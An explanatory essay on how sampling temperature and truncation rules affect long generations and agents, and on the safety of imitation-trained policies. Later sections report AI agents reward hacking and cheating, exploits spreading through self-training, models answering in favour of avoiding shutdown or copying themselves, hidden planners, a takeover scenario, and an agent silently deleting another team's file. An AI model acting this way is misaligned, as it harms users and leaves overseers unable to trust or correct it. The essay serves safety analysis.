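so cooling amplifies the demonstrators' habits as well as the evidence about which action works. In the gambling environment of Paster and colleagues, two thirds of the runs that collected 1 took the safe action, so at temperature 0 a perfect predictor would always take it. But if the demonstrators had chosen the gamble three times as often as the safe action, 60% of those runs would have come from the gamble. The policy would then gamble every time and lose 2.5 on average.

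### Cooling each step or the whole sequence

Software usually applies the temperature to each token separately, so lowering it doesn't always make the most likely complete answers more common.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) illustrates this with a model that answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with a probability of 30% each, and gives an irrelevant answer with a probability of 10%. Two of the sensible answers start with "tap", so "tap" has a probability of 60% at the first step. The table treats the irrelevant answers as a single option with its own first word.

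| Answer | τ = 1 | Each step at τ = 0.5 | Whole answer at τ = 0.5 | Each step near τ = 0 | Whole answer near τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap cabinet | 30% | 39% | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| Tap door | 30% | 39% | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| Close door | 30% | 20% | 32% | 0% | 33% |
| Irrelevant | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature at each step almost eliminates "close door", although it was exactly as likely as the other two sensible answers before the change. Applying the lower temperature to the probabilities of whole answers keeps the three equally likely.

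Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, express the difference as the weight that each method gives to a possible first step. Both sums run over all the complete sequences that begin with that step:

- Cooling each step: (Σ p(sequence))^(1/τ)
- Cooling the whole sequence: Σ p(sequence)^(1/τ)

Cooling each step and cooling the whole sequence can make different first steps more likely. Suppose step A has a probability of 40% and leads to only one continuation, while step B has a probability of 60% and leads to three equally likely ones, so each complete sequence through B has a probability of 20%. If we cool each step at τ = 0.5, the policy samples B 69% of the time. If we cool the whole sequence instead, A has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B has a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the policy samples A 57% of the time.

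The two methods differ because step-by-step cooling rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every step, while whole-sequence cooling rescales them only once, over all complete sequences. At τ = 0.5, the squares of the three probabilities after B sum to 1/3, so step-by-step cooling divides by 1/3, which triples the weight of each sequence through B. After A there is only one option, so the sum is 1 and rescaling has no effect. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every possible sequence. This condition holds in the coding agent's simplest case, where every call has the same 0.1% chance of a deletion whatever happened before.

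Whole-sequence and step-by-step cooling differ when a deletion affects what happens next. If the deletion leaves the project in a confusing state with many possible continuations, each complete sequence that includes it is unlikely, so whole-sequence cooling makes the deletion rarer than step-by-step cooling does. If the deletion leads to a predictable loop, whole-sequence cooling may favour it. A highly probable sequence can still be poor. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, GPT-2 repeated the same phrases over and over.

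Exact whole-sequence cooling is also impractical because, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes, it requires a sum over all possible continuations, the same obstacle to computing exact probabilities in energy-based models. Shih and colleagues approximate it by training the model further, giving more likely texts more weight. On an analogy test where several answers shared a first word, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Large from 29.0% to 31.7% when the program always took the most likely next token, but lowered that of the smallest GPT-2 from 27.5% to 23.0%.

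Karan and Du approximate it without training. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% at temperature 1, 69.0% with ordinary low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with this method. Most of the gain came from lowering the temperature at each step, and the remaining 5.8 points required generating about nine times as many tokens. An agent could use the method to plan a tool call, but it can't rewrite a call that has already deleted a file or sent an email.

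## Experiments on temperature in long runs

In the earlier example with 100,000 nonsensical tokens, text broke down between temperatures of about 1.3 and 1.6. Real models should also fail over a fairly narrow range of temperatures, unless a truncation sampler removes the unlikely tokens first. In November 2026, Roush and colleagues tested this on 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 1 billion to 122 billion parameters.

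### Coding agents at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2

The coding agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent resolves an issue if its patch passes the project's tests. Each attempt takes tens to a few hundred commands and edits. The table shows how many of 100 issues the model Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

| Rule | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, with k = 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
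| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-p, with a threshold of 0.1 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Top-nσ, with n = 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

The choice of sampling rule made almost no difference at temperature 1 but a large one at temperature 2. On 100 fresh issues at temperature 2, three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes resolved 46, 62 and 53 with top-nσ, and none with top-p.

The agents failed because they stopped writing valid commands. A single stray character or broken quotation mark can prevent the software from reading a command. At temperature 1.5, agents averaged 15 malformed commands per run with top-k, 6.6 with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ. At temperature 2, top-k and top-p runs ended after three to nine steps, before the quality of the agent's reasoning could matter. The results therefore provide little evidence about unwanted actions, since a command that deletes the wrong file can be well formed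 and the patch may still pass the tests.

In the table, top-nσ did better at temperature 2 than at temperature 1. At temperature 1, some runs used up their 250 steps, so more ended without a patch. The improvement did not recur on the fresh issues, where the same model resolved 46 at both temperatures. Such comparisons are also noisy. In a separate test on 50 issues, the agent without truncation resolved 46% at temperature 1, and 30% when Roush and colleagues repeated the test.

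Raising the temperature began to reduce accuracy in long reasoning at a lower temperature than that. On competition mathematics problems, the average accuracy of six models fell from 37.5% at temperature 1 to 27.4% at 1.3 with top-p, but stayed at about 40% with top-nσ. Always taking the most likely token scored only 30.6%, because at least half of the reasoning texts ended in a loop.

### How many tokens the samplers let through

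Roush and colleagues recorded how many tokens each rule kept at every step while ten models wrote fiction. The medians were:

| Rule | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 |
| Top-k | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Min-p | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Top-nσ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of tokens kept at each step explains much of the difference in text quality. Across 133 combinations of rule, setting and temperature, the typical number kept had a rank correlation of −0.77 with quality scores from another language model. No combination that kept more than about 100 tokens per step remained usable.

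A correlation could have another cause, so they also tried truncating before applying the temperature, as llama.cpp does by default. With min-p and the usual order, in which temperature is applied first, the text scored 4.6 out of 10 at temperature 1, 2.6 at temperature 2 and 1.1 at temperature 3. With truncation first, it scored 4.6 at both of the higher temperatures. High temperature had therefore lowered the scores by letting in tokens that truncation would otherwise have removed, not by changing the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

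Top-p recovered only partly, from 1.0 to 2.7 at temperature 2. At temperature 1 it kept a median of two tokens but a mean of 73, because it already kept many unlikely tokens on uncertain steps. Top-k did not recover at all, since it keeps about 50 tokens in either order.

Gemma-4-31B was an exception. At temperature 1.5, its agents resolved about half of the fresh issues whichever rule they used. In long texts at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token per step for Gemma, compared with at least 28,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's scores keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they did not test the cap separately. They also could not test closed models, because the providers do not let users control the sampler.

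Keeping even one extra token per step can harm an agent's performance, because at many points in a shell command only one token is correct. Requiring top-nσ to keep at least the top two tokens raised the number of malformed commands per run from 0.04 to 1.4 at temperature 1.5, and from 0.06 to 9.6 at temperature 2. The share of issues resolved fell to 42% and 22%, respectively. In fiction, where many next words are acceptable, the same change at temperature 2 cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 75% to 2% without lowering their quality.

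### Long texts that get worse at temperature 1

Keeping the temperature down does not keep a long text good. Roush and colleagues asked ten models for a novel and forced each to write 16,000 tokens by removing its option to stop. A language model then scored passages of 1,500 tokens from 1 to 10. At temperature 1, every rule produced a decline:

| Rule | First passage | Last passage | Texts ending in a loop |
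|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 4.0 | 2.5 | 41% |
| Top-k | 5.2 | 2.7 | 56% |
| Top-p | 5.2 | 2.5 | 95% |
| Min-p | 5.2 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Top-nσ | 5.2 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Most likely token (τ = 0) | 4.8 | 2.5 | 100% |

Top-nσ, the sampling rule that helped the coding agents, did not stop the decline here. At temperature 2, the results started at 5.1 and ended at 2.4, almost the same as at temperature 1. The rule protects a text from high temperature, but not from whatever else makes long texts worse.

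Loops explain little of the decline. A penalty on repeated phrases made the text more varied and, with the tighter rules, reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but average quality changed by no more than 0.2 points.

Forcing the models to continue accounts for part of the decline. When they could stop and were then told to "Continue", the last passages scored between 3.8 and 4.5. Scores still fell from 5.6 to 4.2 with top-p sampling, but text sampled without truncation started at 4.2 and did not decline. Six newer models wrote better openings, scoring around 7, but their scores fell to around 4 by the end when they were forced to keep writing.

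All of these scores come from a language model. A second model from a different developer ranked the rules and temperatures in nearly the same order, but no humans rated the texts.

Sinha and colleagues also found a decline in accuracy that lowering the temperature does not remove. Their main running-sum experiments used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, so unlucky draws might have started the decline, but they saw the same trends when they repeated the task at temperature 0.

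If the model gets a sum wrong at temperature 0, it gave a wrong digit the highest score, and lowering the temperature cannot correct that. The check covers the decline over successive turns. It does not cover the experiments in which Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the history, or temperatures above 1, where the coding agents failed.

### Randomness that grows with the text

A model's own text can make its next predictions less certain, even at a fixed temperature. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* using *entropy*, the average of −ln p over tokens drawn from the model's predictions, where p is the probability the model gave the drawn token. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely.

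They compared the entropy of a model's predictions as it writes with its log loss on human text. The two are equal for a perfect predictor. If the entropy is higher, the model's writing is more random than human writing and tends to become incoherent. If the entropy is lower, the writing tends to become repetitive.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming solutions. When they sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, entropy per token rose over texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the same length, so the models became less certain because they were conditioned on their own output, not because of length alone.

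Larger models had a smaller gap between entropy and log loss, but only slightly smaller on articles and stories. The gap scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for articles and stories and −0.3 for code, so making a model ten times as large would shrink it by about 11% on text and 50% on code.

A simplified model suggests why code is different. Suppose a text goes wrong for good as soon as it includes a token that appeared only once in the training data. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, then with m training tokens:

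chance of going wrong per step ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

In the programming data α was 1.5, so 1,000 times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth. In the stories it was about 1.1, and the same increase would only halve it. A larger collection of text also contains more rare words, so there are always some the model has seen just once. The measured exponents were close to these predictions, but with only three datasets the match could be a coincidence.

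Lowering the temperature closes the gap, but it also makes the model give less probability to things people actually write. At temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, entropy fell but log loss on human text rose. Truncation and *instruction tuning*, the further training that makes a model follow requests, also trade variety for quality. Instruction tuning left the largest models with too little entropy, which may be part of the reason the instruction-tuned models in the forced-length test looped so often at temperature 1.

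Cao and colleagues prove that the trade is avoidable in principle. Their method gives each candidate token the weight

p^(1 + a) × e^(−a × H)

where H is the expected entropy of everything the model would write after that token, and a is a strength fitted to the data at each step. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, but one leads to continuations with an entropy of 2 and the other to continuations with an entropy of 5, a strength of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 82% and 18%. The method approximates cooling the whole sequence. The proof assumes that another model can predict H accurately, and the method would need a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token, so nobody could use it in this form.

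### Chess players who make different mistakes

Losing variety does no harm when only the best option matters. This is why low temperature let two of Zhang and colleagues' chess models play better than the weaker players they had learned from. The models had 50 million parameters and learned only from the text of recorded games, without seeing a board or a list of the rules. They forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its lower levels.

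For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning after each move rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but in some positions it rose by more than 5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason why the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass its demonstrators. In their view, a player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble one rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes. A vote would then have fewer random mistakes to remove from the play of those rated 1,500.

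They measured variety in each common position as the entropy of the recorded moves divided by its highest possible value, so 0 means everyone played the same move and 1 means all legal moves were equally popular. Variety fell with each rise in the rating limit, which fits the explanation, but the three datasets also differ in skill. The measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position occurs only once.

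In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later varied the demonstrators' errors directly. They simulated experts who wrote about a world of fictional facts. Each expert had the right answer for a random 20% of the facts and a wrong one for the rest. GPT-2, trained on the writing of 100 such experts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was usually the most common. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%.

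Abreu and colleagues show that a model can be right more often than its sources, even when many of them share a misconception, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so each averages 70% across both. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field and the other writes the remaining 10%, a perfect predictor of that text is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, even at temperature 1.

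Better demonstrations, more training or a different design may matter more than any vote. In *CHSM8* (2026), a newer chess transformer played 200 games against the model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on players rated up to 1,500. The newer model won 163, drew 30 and lost 7, a gap of about 363 rating points. *CHSM8* describes a large gap as expected because the older model had learned only from weaker players.

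### Several candidates and a check

Higher temperature can help when a program generates several actions and checks them before executing one. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, tested such a system on a simulated robot arm that had to fit objects into the compartments of a cupboard. At each step, one model proposed several actions, a second model scored each from 0 to 100, and the robot executed the one with the highest score. Both models also continued to train during the task on assessments of how earlier actions had turned out.

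| Temperature | Objects placed successfully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 1.25 | 60.0% |
| 1.5 | 59.8% |
| 1.75 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 47.0% |

At temperature 0 every candidate is the same, so the evaluator has nothing to choose between, and the result was almost identical to the 53.0% the system achieved with one candidate. Six candidates gave the best result, 60.0%, and ten gave 58.8%. Hong and colleagues think that very high temperatures fill the list with incoherent or impossible actions, leaving the evaluator no good option.

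A simpler version of the process shows how temperature and the check work together. Suppose the program draws actions until the check accepts one. If the check accepts a good action with probability s and a bad one with probability f, then:

odds of a good action after the check = odds before the check × s/f

A check that accepts 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones multiplies the odds that an action is good by 9. The earlier policy chooses a working approach 40% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. At temperature 0 it keeps proposing the same action, which the check can only keep rejecting. At temperature 1 the check raises the odds from 2:3 to 6:1, so 86% of accepted actions are good. If a very high temperature produces so much nonsense that only 5% of proposals are good, that share falls to 32%. Success therefore rises with temperature and then falls, as it did for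 the robot.

The quality of the check matters as much as the variety. If the check accepted half of the bad actions, the figure at temperature 1 would be only 55%. The robot experiment's results are consistent with this. Choosing among several candidates raised the success rate from 44.5% to 45.2% without the training during the task, and from 53.5% to 60.2% with it. The training also improved the model that proposed the actions, so better scoring may not fully explain the larger gain.

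Majority voting is a weak substitute for checking the answers. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, voting on several answers per turn used about as many tokens as written reasoning but helped much less. A coding agent can choose between candidates better with tests than with a vote, if it can run each candidate in a separate copy of the project.

A check also filters out only errors that affect what it measures. If it scores progress on the task, and a stray deletion does not affect progress, it accepts actions with and without the deletion equally often, so s/f is 1 and the check does not change the deletion rate produced by the temperature. A developer who raised the coding agent's temperature from 1 to 1.2 to get more varied candidates could see its success rate improve while its stray deletions tripled, from 0.1% to 0.3% of calls.

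## Rare unwanted actions in policies trained by imitation

A check on task progress doesn't stop a coding agent from deleting a file that nobody asked it to touch. Imitation makes such deletions rare if the people in the training data rarely made them and the model predicts those people well. But the probability can grow when an operator requests a high return or when developers train the model on its own runs.

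### The case for imitation

Marks (2022) argued in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that agents built from generative models should be safer than agents trained to maximise a reward. A *generative model* learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, which for a sequence-model policy is recorded behaviour.

Sam Marks expects a decision transformer asked for a high score to try to play like a person who scores highly, unlike an agent that pursues a high score by any means. Marks compares this to the difference between two ways of making a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model given the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking picture because it imitates real ones.

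Demonstrations also reflect preferences that the reward leaves out. If the demonstrators never knocked over a vase, the model is unlikely to knock one over, even if the score has no penalty for it. Marks applies the same reasoning to cheating and deception. The model also breaks no vases during training, because it learns from recordings.

However, such a policy can't do much better than its best demonstrators. The approach also requires people who can demonstrate the task safely, and Marks doubts that people can do this for something like managing a power grid.

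Marks describes parts of the case as sketches and lists several ways it could fail. Unfamiliar inputs may produce unfamiliar behaviour, although image and text models given gibberish tend to produce normal-looking output, which Marks counts as weak evidence against this worry. The network may also reproduce human behaviour by an unexpected method. If it planned three moves ahead, for example, a slight change that made it plan four could alter its behaviour in ways people would not foresee. Unwanted behaviour may also be statistically close to wanted behaviour, since changing one command can turn a careful clean-up into one that deletes a colleague's work. Finally, a network could imitate accurately and still have developed goals of its own.

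In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that the cautious demonstrators stayed away from vases, so the recordings contain little about what to do next to one, and a policy that drifts too close may behave erratically. Marks agreed that this problem remains. For example, if the policy drifted next to a vase in 1% of runs and knocked it over in a fifth of those, it would break a vase in 0.2% of runs, although no demonstrator ever did.

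### How a high request amplifies a rare action

Even in states covered by its training data, a policy can take a rare action much more often than its demonstrators did. Suppose the demonstrators used an *exploit*, a way to collect the reward without doing the task, in 0.1% of runs. The exploit always earns the top return, while normal play earns it 1% of the time.

Out of 100,000 recorded runs, 100 use the exploit and earn the top return. Another 999 earn the top return without it. A policy conditioned on the top return imitates these 1,099 runs, so it uses the exploit about 9% of the time, or 91 times as often as the demonstrators.

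The amplification depends on how rarely normal play achieves the requested return:

| Normal play earns the requested return | Policy uses the exploit |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1% |
| 1% of the time | 9% |
| 0.1% of the time | 50% |
| 0.01% of the time | 91% |
| Never | 100% |

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating that relied on the same connection between high scores and cheating. On one set of tasks, METR's staff manually inspected runs by OpenAI's o3 model that had abnormally high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run on that kind of task and found many more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not scored highly. A policy conditioned on high scores would mainly imitate the attempts that worked.

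On pass/fail tasks, high scores did not help distinguish cheating from honest success, because a successful cheat gets the same score. Requesting success also amplifies cheating much less on these tasks. If half of normal runs succeed, the request can at most roughly double the share of runs that use the exploit.

Conditioning does not amplify actions that have no effect on the return, such as stray deletions that leave the coding agent's score unchanged.

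### The cap and quantilizers

The reweighting formula multiplies the probability of an action a by P(g | a) / P(g), where g is the requested outcome. Since P(g | a) can't exceed 1:

P(a | g) ≤ P(a) / P(g)

Conditioning can therefore make an action at most 1/P(g) times as likely. In the example, P(g) is 1.099%, so the cap is 91. The exploit reaches the cap because it always earns the top return.

Jessica Taylor had already proposed a decision rule with a cap of this kind, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base policy that people trust, ranks the possible actions by their expected value, and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's probability. With q = 5%, no action becomes more than 20 times as likely as before. The same limit applies to average harm:

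average harm ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base policy

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought to describe, provided that the base policy rarely causes it.

Marks favours a similar method, a version of return conditioning in which the program requests a return at a high percentile of those seen so far, such as the 95th, and raises the request as results improve. If the request covers any return in the top 5%, conditioning can again multiply an exploit's probability by at most 20, for example from 0.1% to 2%. Unlike Taylor's rule, this method selects runs by their actual results, so it also favours lucky gambles.

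Marks is more nervous about drawing runs in proportion to

P(run) × exp(return)

because this has no fixed cap. If the exploit earns 10 points more than normal play, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which takes it from 0.1% to 96%. The post's appendix shows that this policy is also the one that maximises the average return minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning with such a penalty therefore aims for the same policy, although developers can make the penalty stronger.

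Lowering the temperature can reduce or increase the exploit's share, depending on the request. If the policy is choosing only between the exploit and normal play, a temperature of 0.5 cuts a 9% share to about 1% but raises a 91% share to 99%.

### Capping each step or the whole run

Some harms require several unusual actions in a row. Suppose a harm takes three, and the base policy takes each with a probability of 1% given the ones before, so it causes the harm once in a million runs. If a new policy can make any whole run at most 20 times as likely as under the base policy, it causes the harm in at most 20 runs in a million. If the same cap applies to each action instead, each probability can reach 20%, and the harm can occur in 0.2³ = 0.8% of runs, or 8,000 in a million.

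In general, if the harm needs k unusual actions, a cap of C on each step allows amplification of up to C^k, while a cap of C on the whole run limits it to C. Another commenter on Marks's post similarly pointed out that a quantilizer could take a series of actions that each look human but add up to a plan no human would follow.

A decision transformer that subtracts each reward from the requested return conditions every step on the same final return. If it predicts perfectly and the environment is deterministic, the factors from successive steps cancel, so the amplification of the whole run stays below 1/P(g). With chance events, the factors no longer cancel, because after bad luck the policy conditions again on a return that has become less likely.

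Choosing a new request at every step can have the same effect. With δ = 0.1, the adaptive method of Ding and colleagues allows roughly tenfold amplification per step, so their limit on the divergence from recorded behaviour grows with the length of the run.

### When a policy discovers an exploit

Marks considers the *online decision transformer* as a way to improve on human performance. It first learns from recorded runs, then acts, adds its own runs to the data and continues training. The training data can therefore come to include exploits that no demonstrator used.

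Marks expected such behaviour to spread slowly, which would give people time to notice it and respond. Branwen thought a single discovery could be enough to trigger it. For example, a policy might aim for the 95th percentile of past returns, which is about 125 if they averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15. One run then finds an exploit worth 10,000. In Branwen's view, a capable model would revise its estimate of the possible returns, and so of what counts as a high one, and start using the exploit at once. A model that understands language might not need to find the exploit itself, because someone could mention it.

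Marks replied that Branwen had misunderstood conditioning, which trains the model to act as past runs with the requested return did, rather than to maximise its chance of getting that return. The program also calculates the percentile from stored runs, so the network does not set its own target. If 10,000 runs are stored, the top 5% contains 500, of which one used the exploit. A policy that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 badly, so an accurate policy uses it in about one run in 500.

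Branwen also suggested that an exploit might give the policy enough control to hit any requested score exactly, while play without the exploit does so only some of the time. The formula already covers such an exploit, which has P(g | a) = 1 and so reaches the cap but can't exceed it.

Marks's reply is correct for a policy that predicts its stored runs accurately. Branwen's objection is stronger when the network sets its own request, as in some of the methods described earlier, because one extreme result could shift its estimate of what is achievable. The objection also applies if an operator sees the score of 10,000 and requests it, because the only run the policy can then copy is the one that used the exploit.

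Even where Marks is right about the first update, repeated training can make the exploit common quickly. Suppose each new set of 10,000 runs replaces the last, and the policy always imitates the top 5%:

| Round | Runs that use the exploit | Chance that a review of 100 runs includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

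Reviewers would probably notice the exploit in round 2, but they would have only one more round before it became dominant. Smaller updates would give them more time.

Marks suggests keeping a fixed share of human runs in the data, such as half. In this simple model, that cuts the growth from twentyfold to tenfold per round, which delays the takeover by about one round. Stopping the growth requires human runs to make up at least 95% of the data. Alternatively, reviewers could give exploit runs a low score, but they would have to catch at least 95% of them.

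The exploit's share grows because runs with high returns are selected for training. As one commenter pointed out, training a model on its own samples without selection produces no change on average. The share could still drift up or down by chance.

An exploit can also affect behaviour outside the task where the model learned it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A cap calculated for one exploit does not cover such side effects.

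### When the model overestimates a rare action

The cap multiplies the model's probability for an action, which may be much higher than the demonstrators'. Suppose people use an exploit in 1 in a million runs, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. If normal play earns the requested return in 1 in 100 runs and the exploit always earns it, the policy uses the exploit in about 1 in 100 runs. With an accurate model, the policy would use it in about 1 in 10,000.

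Training hardly penalises a policy for overestimating the probability of rare actions. Giving a probability of 0.01% to an action that never happens adds only about 0.0001 to the average log loss. A policy could therefore be an excellent predictor and still overestimate the probability of many rare actions by a factor of 100.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda addressed the problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) with an imitator that asks for help when uncertain. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 70% to left and 30% to right, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator what to do in the remaining 10% of cases.

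As long as a correct model stays in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as a result, events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the imitator in control, even in environments that never reset. The imitator also queries the demonstrator less and less often as it learns. The guarantee requires a correct model among the candidates and a demonstrator who is available to answer. Comparing many models at every step would also take a lot of computation for a large network.

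In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter give a less formal argument that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

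Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary, including one by Branwen. In Branwen's scenario, a language model infers from its own recent text that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI, and then continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could only outline such a takeover, so a model that imitates the author would produce the same kind of outline, which would not work as a real plan.

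Another argument is that the network might contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals afterwards, which is similar to Marks's worry about networks with their own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would not improve accuracy during training, because another part of the network would have to do the imitating. They expect training to gradually remove the planner or put its parameters to better use.

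These arguments offer little reassurance about ordinary unwanted actions, because people do delete files, cut corners and cheat. They also assume that the policy only imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell studied policies trained for reward with a penalty on KL divergence from an imitator, and concluded that the penalty may not keep an advanced policy safe.

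The divergence penalty can be small even when a policy makes a rare event certain. If the policy otherwise follows the imitator, making an event with probability p certain adds ln(1/p) to the total divergence. For an exploit with a probability of 0.1%, that is about 6.9 for the whole run, or 0.007 per step over 1,000 steps. A developer who monitors the per-step average could easily overlook an increase that small.

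Cohen and colleagues argue that unfamiliar situations make the problem worse. In a situation that has never occurred, a cautious predictor gives some probability to many kinds of behaviour, because its data don't settle what the demonstrator would do. A policy trained for reward can then bring about such a situation and choose a behaviour that scores well while diverging little from the predictor, even if the demonstrator would never choose it. They propose keeping the policy close to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

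### Estimating rates too low to see in tests

Developers can apply a cap only if they know roughly how often the original policy takes the unwanted action. If they run n tests and see no cases, the rate may still be above zero. By the accumulation formula, a rate of p gives a clean test with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A test of 1,000 tool calls with no deletions is therefore consistent with a deletion rate as high as 0.3% per call, or 3,000 deletions in a million calls. At the agent's true rate of 0.1%, a test of that length would have no deletions 37% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 calls without a deletion.

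A test that finds no unwanted actions is even weaker evidence if the monitor may have missed some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search agents' runs for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds for this reason. If a monitor catches 80% of cases and finds none in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.75/n.

Measuring the probability of an unwanted behaviour gives more information from the same number of tests than counting the cases where it occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. They can calculate this from the model's token probabilities if the behaviour is a specific answer, and they estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query if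 the behaviour is broader. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in one try may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1% or 2%.

Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. A larger deployment will include more extreme queries than any in the test, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will go. They found that −ln p for the riskiest queries tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. The table gives an invented example in which −ln p halves with each tenfold increase:

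| How rare the query is | −ln p | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

The method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, it used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

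Jones and colleagues also estimated the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance follows the accumulation formula, with a different probability for each query. It could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

A second set of tests is closer to unwanted actions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to set up a model for a particular job. For each prompt, they measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error was 14 points,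 compared with 18 for the simpler method.

Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does as an agent. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest, and they assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. That assumption fails if users adapt their requests after each refusal, or if an agent's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states.

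The approach could still help with the coding agent. At each of 1,000 test calls, a developer with access to the model's token probabilities could calculate the chance of a particular deletion command. Even if the agent never ran the command, the 1,000 probabilities would show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few situations. The calculation is harder for unwanted actions that can take many forms, because the developer would have to sample repeatedly from each state.

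### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its headline figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

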